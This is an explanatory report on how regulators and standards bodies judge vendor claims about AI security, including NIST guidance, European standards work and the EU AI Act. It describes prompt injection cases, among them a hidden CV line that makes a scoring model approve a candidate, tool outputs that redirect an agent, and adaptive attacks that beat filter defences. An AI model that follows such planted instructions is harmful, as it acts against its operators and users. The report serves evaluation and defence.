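# How Standards Bodies and Regulators Can Assess Security Claims About AI Systems

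## Security claims about AI systems and the bodies that judge them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data and process inputs, and of defences against them. It matters outside research because companies that sell AI systems, or products that protect them, tell customers how well these resist attack. A security claim is a statement that a named AI system resists a named kind of attack to a stated degree. Most buyers can't check these claims themselves, so checking tends to fall to standards bodies, regulators, auditors and government testing institutes, which differ widely in what they can demand.

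A typical claim is CrowdStrike's 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" for *Falcon Guardian*, a product that monitors AI agents (programs in which a model acts through software tools). The main such attack is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's or user's intent. According to a footnote, the figure comes from CrowdStrike's internal benchmark testing. The company also says the product detects injections across more than 200 techniques. Other claims are vaguer, such as Akamai's statement that its *Firewall for AI* "detects and blocks prompt injection", which includes no detection rate.

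### What a 99% figure leaves out

Even if the 99% figure is accurate, a buyer reading the product page doesn't know which system CrowdStrike tested (the filter alone or in front of a particular model with particular tools), which attacks it used, or whether the people who wrote those attacks knew anything about the filter.

The page also gives no rate of false alarms. That rate matters because a filter that blocks every message detects 100% of attacks. Suppose a company's agents read a million messages a day, 100 of them malicious. A filter with 99% detection catches 99 of the 100. If it also flags 1% of the harmless messages, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in a hundred is real. Staff will probably start to ignore the alerts, or loosen the filter until it no longer detects 99% of attacks.

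An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Real tries aren't independent. A filter might fail only on a few odd phrasings that most attackers never find, which helps the defender, but an attacker who can see which tries came close may succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

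A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources under which a security claim is meant to hold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's design but not its parameters.

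The Google DeepMind paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much these assumptions can change a measured result. The experiment used 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to carry out a user's request, and an attacker plants text in a tool's output to make the model call an unrelated tool. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the model ends up logging vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker was a team of AI agents that saw the result of each attempt and revised the next.

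Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model the researchers tested, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacking agents had 150 attempts at each, and in 66% when they had up to 320. Those agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the researchers used three weaker Gemini models as attackers, the target resisted in 100% of scenarios at 150 attempts. This fell to 92% when one of the weaker attackers could read the target's reasoning. All four figures are correct, and they differ because the attackers differed in model, number of attempts and access to the target's reasoning. None of them measures the security of the product a customer would use, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model.

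Most papers report attack success rather than resistance, and the rate can be a share of attempts or a share of attacked tasks. Kurakin and colleagues count tasks, so 66% resistance is a 34% attack success rate. If they counted attempts instead, and every scenario that held used all 320 of its attempts, the same run would give 34 successes in more than 21,000 attempts, or under 0.2%. A vendor could report either number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, come from comparing rates that don't measure the same thing.

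### Four kinds of attack, and why patching doesn't end them

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Security claims also cover three older classes of attack. Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. In an example from a January 2024 NIST announcement, markings on a stop sign make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign. Poisoning corrupts training data or a model so that the finished system misbehaves. For example, an attacker could slip a lot of abusive language into the conversation records from which a chatbot learns, and the chatbot would pick it up as a normal way to talk to customers. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST guidance, said in the same announcement that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Given the opening words of a passage, for example, some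 language models have completed it with email addresses and phone numbers from their training data.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a prompt injection attack on a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction.

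David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. They can't build the same guarantee into a language model, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full fix.

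Evasion and poisoning are hard to fix because the fault lies in what the model has learned, and there is usually no single line of code to correct. NIST points out that getting a model to unlearn specific bad examples after training can be hard. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers often rely on, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can undo them.

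The software developer Simon Willison (2025) says that parameterised queries protect his systems completely against SQL injection, and that if he applies them wrongly he can fix the mistake and restore full protection. He can't do this with a filter that works 99% of the time, because its protection was never complete. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he writes that catching "95% of attacks", as vendors claim to do, would be a failing grade in web security. This seems right when the filter is the only thing protecting a company's files from an attack in a stranger's email, but it is too harsh when the filter is one layer among several. David C warns readers to "beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection", yet recommends techniques that make it harder, alongside ordinary non-AI limits on what the system can do.

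### How a claim can mislead

Some security claims are false because the vendor never ran the test, or ran it and published a different number. Claims are harder for a regulator to judge when everyone involved may be honest.

A security claim may hold only under a narrow threat model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario when weaker models attacked it with 150 attempts each. Someone who reads "100% resistance" without those conditions will imagine a stronger attacker than the test used.

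A claim can also rest on a weak test. The most important distinction is between a fixed test, whose attacks the testers chose before examining the defence, and an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against that particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried both on two simple defences. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model doesn't lose track of it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and a developer who had run only that benchmark could have reported this figure in good faith. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

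The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against a range of defences on a small open model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. But some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded up to 50% of the time, so the fixed test can't be trusted even to rank defences.

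An attack described as adaptive may still be weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack against a defence outside the model succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This seems odd, since an attacker who adapts can always fall back on the standard attack. The paper acknowledges that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Few product pages include such a caveat, and a regulator should view those that do more favourably.

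Finally, a claim can go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues note that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the result may change when someone invents a new attack or the model improves. By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models, so a buyer now learns very little from a pass on such a test. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest among human attackers worked on recent Gemini models. That figure was accurate for the attacks available at the time, but in November the DeepMind team's swarm of agents found a successful attack in a third of its scenarios.

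### Who writes the requirements and who checks them

Official documents on AI security differ greatly in authority, and vendors' marketing tends to blur the differences. Guidance is voluntary advice. Vassilev and colleagues say in a footnote that their NIST document creates no legal standard or requirement and gives nobody a legal defence, so a vendor who "follows NIST guidance" has met no legal test by doing so. A standard sets out requirements or methods agreed through a recognised body, such as the European standards body ETSI, whose TS 104 223 covers baseline security for AI systems. Following a standard is also usually voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it. Regulation is binding and carries penalties. Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, and either the provider or an outside body may carry it out. The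 assessment is only as demanding as those requirements, so if they require only tests against known attacks, a system can conform and still be vulnerable to new ones.

A standards body writes requirements, and doesn't normally test products or punish anyone. NIST only partly fits this description, despite its name. Its AI consortium prepares "zero drafts", early texts that go into a standards process led by the private sector, as Executive Gov reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. A regulator enforces the law and, depending on its powers, can demand evidence, order changes or impose fines. An auditor compares a company's evidence with a set of criteria and gives an opinion, which depends heavily on how much the company lets the auditor see.

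A testing institute examines the systems themselves. The main American one is a small centre in the Commerce Department that has changed its name more than once. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, and that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Edwards adds that developers often hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can learn what the models are capable of. Such an evaluation is useful for national security but provides no evidence that the safeguards work, and a company that cites it as evidence that they do is misleading people.

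The centre is now called CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story carried in November, reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article compares this with car safety, where one federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISSI does some of the testing, and companies take part voluntarily.

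### The "snake oil" warning

When NIST published an earlier edition of its guidance in January 2024, its computer scientist Apostol Vassilev said that nobody had solved some theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms. "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil," he added. He was criticizing people who claim to have solved those problems, not every AI security product. In the announcement, NIST also told developers and users to be wary of anyone who claims a foolproof method. Vassilev has since gone further, arguing in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no fully robust set of guardrails can exist.

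A regulator who accepts Vassilev's warning can reject a promise of complete protection without testing it. But CrowdStrike advertises 99%, and a vendor who promises a measured reduction in attacks doesn't contradict the warning. For claims like these, the regulator has to determine whether the evidence supports the number against the attackers the buyer will face, and whether it still does when the buyer relies on it.

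## How guidance on attacks against AI is written, and by whom

To judge a security claim, a regulator needs names for the attacks and some idea of which defences work. NIST's guidance on adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, covers both, and since 2023 it has stated that it is intended to inform other standards. Its wording can therefore end up in documents with much more authority. The committee that writes the European standards, by contrast, consults and votes under formal rules, but those rules also keep its members' employers confidential.

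### From a 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST published a first draft taxonomy, IR 8269, in October 2019. In March 2023 Vassilev and his only co-author at that stage, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, replaced it with a new draft. Full editions followed in January 2024 and March 2025.

Each time, the authors say they reviewed the literature, talked to experts and drew on their own research. NIST takes comments on a draft, and its Editorial Review Board approves the final text. No outside organisation gets a vote, although a footnote describes NIST guides as "consensus-created".

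The literature on attacks against AI is too large for anyone to review in full. Vassilev and Oprea searched a preprint archive for papers from 2021 and 2022 and got more than 5,000 results. They said they were categorising the most widely studied and effective attacks rather than surveying all of them, so their selection depended heavily on their judgement of which attacks those were.

| Version | Authors' employers | Main content added |
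|---|---|---|
| March 2023 draft | NIST, Northeastern University | Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks |
| January 2024 edition | The same, plus Robust Intelligence | A separate part on generative AI, including prompt injection and supply chain attacks |
| March 2025 edition | NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, US AI Safety Institute, UK AI Security Institute | Sections on agents, benchmarks and evaluation, and an identifier for each attack |

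The public could comment on the 2023 draft from 8 March to 30 September. Its authors thanked organisations that had already sent comments, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, MIT and Google. They thanked commenters in the later editions too, but without naming them. NIST warns that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can request them to find out what a company asked for.

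The 2023 draft had no part on generative AI, so public commenters had no text on prompt injection to review. Vassilev and colleagues added one for the 2024 edition, with separate sections on direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants them in something the model will read. NIST approved that edition on 2 January 2024, three months after the comment period closed. The sections most relevant to today's products therefore first appeared with less public scrutiny than the older material on evasion and poisoning. This probably did little harm, since Vassilev and colleagues revised the text again within 15 months and received comments on that version too.

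Some of the vocabulary has changed between editions. The 2024 section on "direct prompt injection attacks" corresponds to a 2025 section on "direct prompting attacks", and "abuse violations" have become "misuse violations". A vendor who uses NIST's terms should therefore say which edition they come from. A company that advertises protection against "prompt injection" could easily specify what it means by using the 2025 edition's identifiers, which are NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, has a June 2025 notice of an error on the first page of the index.

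The guidance is much less useful to someone who has to test a system. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.) has about eight pages on evasion attacks and defences against them, but only about a page on agents and benchmarks combined, both new sections, and less than a page on evaluation. It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because this depends heavily on the application. A regulator can take definitions and a list of attacks from it, but will have to look elsewhere for a test procedure or a pass mark.

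### Authors from a vendor and from government

Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson became authors with the 2024 edition. Both worked for Robust Intelligence, which sold products for testing and protecting AI models. Cisco bought the company later that year. The two other new authors, Xander Davies of the UK government's testing institute and Maia Hamin of the US government's, joined in 2025. On 1 April 2025 NIST replaced the PDF so that the affiliations reflected "recent corporate acquisitions and institutional renaming".

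Staff from security vendors and testing institutes can bring useful experience to the guidance. Vendor staff are likely to see how ordinary companies connect models to their documents and databases, which a university researcher may never see. Institute staff may have examined models before release. Without these contributors, the guidance would rely even more on published papers, and academics tend to publish on attacks that make interesting research, which aren't always the ones that customers face.

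The vendor's employees also have a conflict of interest. Their employer gains if buyers think the threats are serious, and gains more if the guidance recommends the kind of product it sells. This could bias the guidance even if the employees are honest, because someone who has spent years building filters for AI models will probably think it sensible to recommend filters. Government staff also have interests, though less obviously financial ones. An institute that evaluates models benefits when official guidance treats evaluation as important, and the sections on benchmarks and evaluation first appeared in the same edition that added authors from the institutes.

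The timing suggests that this may have shaped the text, because the material on prompt injection and supply chains was added when the authors from Robust Intelligence joined. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so any update to the guidance in 2023 would very likely have added prompt injection. A change between the 2024 and 2025 editions is also weak evidence against vendor influence. The 2024 edition has a section on deserialisation, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opens a malicious model file. Security companies sell scanners that look for this, but the section is missing from the table of contents of the 2025 edition, which has the same two vendor authors.

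The outline and stated aims of the guidance show no sign of favouring a vendor, and the 2024 edition added a section on the theoretical limits of robustness, which would do little to help sell defences. Vendor influence would more likely appear in the details, such as which defences are described favourably and whose research is cited for them. Before copying a passage on defences into a binding requirement, a regulator could check for such influence by comparing the passage with what Robust Intelligence and Cisco were selling at the time.

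NIST doesn't make it easy to check the guidance for vendor influence. The title page lists each author's employer, so readers can see which vendor might have influenced it. But the front matter includes no declaration of financial interests, and it states that the authors "contributed equally", so readers can't tell who wrote which part.

### NIST's other work on AI security

NIST AI 100-2 takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 as voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of these has much to do with attacks, so the security content may well stay the same. But the instruction shows that an administration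 can order changes to NIST's guidance directly, without a comment period.

Two other NIST projects adapt general cybersecurity advice to AI. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three problems: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The control overlays, which NIST proposed in an August 2025 concept paper, are selections from its catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses such as a single AI agent or a team of agents. The overlays are closer to an auditor's checklist than NIST AI 100-2 is. But if a vendor claims to follow an early draft from either project, NIST may have changed the text since.

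In January 2026 the NIST centre that tests advanced AI published a request for information on the security of AI agents, with responses due in March. An agency issues such a request before any draft, to ask outsiders what the threats are, which defences work and how to measure them. Those with most to say are often the companies selling agents or protection for them. In October 2026 NIST issued practices on AI incidents with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

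CISA is easy to confuse with CAISI, the testing centre, but they are separate bodies. The testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute when Hamin worked on the March 2025 edition. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and has since become CAISSI. A company that advertises work with the centre under any of these three names is referring to the same small office.

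### How JTC 21 drafts, consults and votes

The EU's AI Act states in general terms what high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. JTC 21, the committee responsible for these standards, was set up in June 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained the procedure in unusual detail.

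The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent the first one for AI in 2023, before the Act passed, and an amended one in 2025. National standards bodies then appoint experts, who write the drafts in working groups. The meetings can be large. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports more than 160 participants at the committee's May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, including observers from Canada and Japan.

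When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC put it out to enquiry. Anyone may comment through the national members. Normally the experts then revise the draft and the members hold a formal vote on the final text. If the text passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify it and offer it to the Commission. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

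JTC 21 fell badly behind schedule. The Commission wrote that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. In November 2025, ETUC reported that their Technical Board had made two decisions in October to speed up the committee's work. A delayed AI standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive, and comments could wait for the next version.

The change saves months, and the national bodies still vote once, at the enquiry. But the formal vote normally lets them see how the drafters handled their objections. Suppose a national body supports a draft overall but comments that its test for prompt injection uses only old attacks. Under the ordinary procedure, the drafters could fix the test and the members would vote on the result. Without that vote, the standard can be published with the weak test still in it, and providers can rely on it until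 a second version appears. This could be harmful for a security standard, since attacks may change faster than the committee revises its text.

The Commission's review is the main safeguard against a weak draft. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

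They used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on for harmonised standards in general. One criterion is that tests must be reproducible and let people verify compliance objectively. This works for most products but is awkward for AI security, because the easiest test to reproduce is a fixed one. Two competent teams running adaptive attacks can reach different figures for the same system, even if the drafters specify the number of attempts and the attacker's access. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of a company. A strict reading of this could make it hard to require that a provider's own testers be skilled at attacking AI.

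JTC 21 couldn't save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because the Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and its purpose differ too much from those of the AI Act. JTC 21 therefore produced its own quality management standard, EN 18286. In late 2026 it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to appear in the Official Journal, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. EN 18286 covers the provider's management system, and a separate draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity.

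### ETSI and ISO

ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, produced a standard on AI security sooner, largely because governments had already written most of the content. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with the American agency CISA, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The British government turned these guidelines into a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, after a public consultation. ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, a few months later. It then published a full European standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of the year.

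The text gained authority at each step, but its substance changed much less. ETSI's members, many of them companies, can approve a technical specification (TS) themselves, while a European standard (EN) needs a vote by the national standards organisations. The move from TS to EN therefore shows that more countries accepted the document, but not that anyone tested whether systems built to it resist attack better.

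A buyer could also easily take "Complies with European standard EN 304 223" to mean that a product complies with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, not ETSI, which published EN 304 223. The label may therefore be true and useful without showing compliance with the Act.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, in which national bodies vote and send comments. Like NIST AI 100-2, it does not set requirements, so even the finished document would give an auditor little to certify a product against.

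### Who takes part in the European work

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the JTC 21 committee represented companies or consultancies. The group complained to the Ombudsman that July, arguing that a few large companies dominate the committee's work and that the public has a right to know who writes rules with legal effect.

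The European Commission replied with a different figure, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be correct. The Observatory counted committee members, while the questionnaire asked about the working groups and covered only people who answered it. How each one classified independents may matter even more. A self-employed consultant with technology companies as clients might count as a consultancy in the first figure and as an independent in the second. The Observatory has asked for consultants to disclose their clients, and until they do, outsiders can't tell which description is fairer. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A company that pays three engineers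 to draft text full-time probably affects a standard more than ten members who occasionally attend meetings.

The Commission mainly argues that the work needs industry, because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge of how the systems work, and because the companies that build AI are also the main users of the finished standards. The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and therefore much of the expertise.

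This is a persuasive reason to let companies take part, but a much weaker one for keeping their names secret. NIST has used a vendor's expertise since 2024 and printed the vendor's name on the title page. Under JTC 21's code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Observatory that it held no documents showing where the experts work.

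Secrecy matters more for security standards than for many others, because a small technical choice can decide which companies' products pass. A product can pass a test that allows an attacker 10 attempts and fail one that allows 300. If a member proposes 10, others need to know whether that member's employer sells a product that fails at 300.

Groups outside industry also have a place in the committee. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all four follow the AI work. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. These roles are substantial, and they are evidence against the view that big technology companies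 simply run the committee.

Limited funding restricts what these groups can do. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, and ANEC about €1.37 million. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. None of the four is primarily concerned with attacks on AI. Although a trade union can spot a standard that ignores workers, it will rarely have someone on staff who can tell when a test for evasion is weak.

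### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Much of it concerned when a standard becomes law. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, and that it must refuse to release them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

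In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

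The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the official summary of her decision, she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She stressed that transparency is important in any procedure that will play a key role in implementing EU law, encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

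Both sides can quote this decision, but a regulator should be careful with it. Anjinho judged only the Commission's conduct, because her office oversees EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Her finding of "no maladministration" therefore doesn't mean that she examined JTC 21's drafts for industry influence and found none. She also relied heavily on the Commission's review. That review can catch a standard that is vague or omits part of the law. But at least one of the dozen or so officials involved would have to know enough about attacks to notice a clear, reproducible test that a skilled attacker can beat. The Commission says it has the necessary expertise and cites its experience from the February 2025 review.

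On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that may change some of the transparency rules. According to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the proposal aims to make standard-setting more transparent, help smaller companies take part, and give the public free access to certain standards that EU laws refer to. It would also cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council. Even four years is a long time in this field. The term "prompt injection" was about a month old in October 2022, four years before the proposal.

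## How voluntary guidance becomes a legal duty

NIST AI 100-2 has no legal force of its own, but a legislature, a government buyer or a judge can rely on it without NIST's approval.

Guidance can gain legal effect in four main ways. The European Commission can cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a legislature can name a document in a statute, a buyer can write it into a contract, and a court or agency can use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Ideas and definitions can also spread less visibly, when drafters of a standard copy them from guidance.

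### Contracts and courts

The simplest way to make guidance binding is to put it in a contract. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 as a set of recommendations for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors, which federal agencies could put into their contracts. The US Defense Department did so, and its contractors who handle such information have had to implement the recommendations since the end of 2017. A hospital could require a software supplier to test for indirect prompt injection as NIST AI 100-2 defines it. A contract term that says only "follow NIST AI 100-2" would achieve much less, because the document has no test procedure or pass mark.

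In an American negligence case, guidance can be evidence of what a careful company would have done, but it usually isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be less careful than it should be. An AI vendor that takes the same precautions as its competitors could lose a case for the same reason.

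Agencies can be similarly cautious. In a 2016 article about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the US Federal Trade Commission wrote that the framework was consistent with its own approach to data security. But it added that the framework isn't a checklist and that there is really no such thing as complying with it.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The EU's route is more formal. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Where appropriate, their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model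 flaws.

NIST uses many of the same terms as Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. Both rely on the same research, so the overlap doesn't show that the EU borrowed the terms from NIST. Article 15(5) doesn't mention prompt injection, which had no name when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. A regulator would probably have to treat prompt injection as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, or as an attack that exploits a flaw in the model.

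The article also sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which a provider could read in many ways. Finck (2025) finds legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, both of which require resilience against disruptions to performance. The boundary between them can be awkward. A smudge on an X-ray that misleads a diagnostic system is a robustness problem under Article 15(4), but if someone alters the X-ray to cause the same error, it is a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5).

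The European Commission left the details to CEN and CENELEC. Its amended request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks for separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5). Where applicable, the standards must also include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

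The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as consolidated findings that people in the field accept as good practice. This doesn't necessarily include the latest research. The definition is sensible for most products, since a toy manufacturer, for example, can't redesign its toys whenever new research is published. It fits AI security less well because the newest attacks are often the ones that work.

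### How the presumption of conformity works

A provider doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but gains a legal advantage by doing so. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains this with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products. A toymaker that follows a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity, so a regulator treats the toy as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The 17 drafts don't have this effect yet.

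Under the AI Act, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and only for the legal requirements it covers. Each standard shows this coverage in an Annex Z (Annex ZA in the cybersecurity draft), which matches its clauses to articles of the Act. The European Commission requires this annex to identify any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part.

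EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, shows how narrow a presumption of conformity can be. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October. Arthur Cox explain that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. A vendor's claim of "conformity with the harmonised standard for the AI Act" may therefore be true even if the vendor has shown nothing about Article 15(5), on cybersecurity.

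Suppose the provider of the CV-scoring system in David C's example follows a cited cybersecurity standard, and an authority then finds that one hidden sentence gets any candidate approved. The authority has to show that the system falls short of Article 15(5), not just that it would have preferred more testing. A working attack is strong evidence but may not be conclusive, because the article requires an appropriate level of protection, not a perfect one. The Act also lets authorities intervene when a system complies with its rules but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

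Following a standard doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make this clear for products such as toys and machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

No standards yet exist that would give general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission hasn't requested any. Developers are directed to a code of practice instead, but it can't provide that presumption.

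### What the draft cybersecurity standard asks of a provider

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC published in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence*. The "pr" marks it as a draft, and its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. A vendor that claims to "comply with EN 18282" is therefore citing a standard that does not yet exist.

The public can read only part of it for free. The sample includes the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of clauses 5 to 12 and Annex ZA. The full text costs €149.80 or more, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The headings show what a provider has to address, but not how strict the requirements are.

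| Clause | What the provider addresses, judging by the headings | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An overall cybersecurity framework and its required outcomes | 1 page |
| 6 | The system's circumstances and the assets that need protection | 2 pages |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities specific to AI | 1 page |
| 8 | Threats that could exploit them | 2 pages |
| 9 | Which risks are relevant, and which to accept | 1 page |
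| 10 | Measures against each kind of attack | 12 pages |
| 11 | Testing, including acceptance criteria | 3 pages |
| 12 | Documentation of all of the above | 3 pages |

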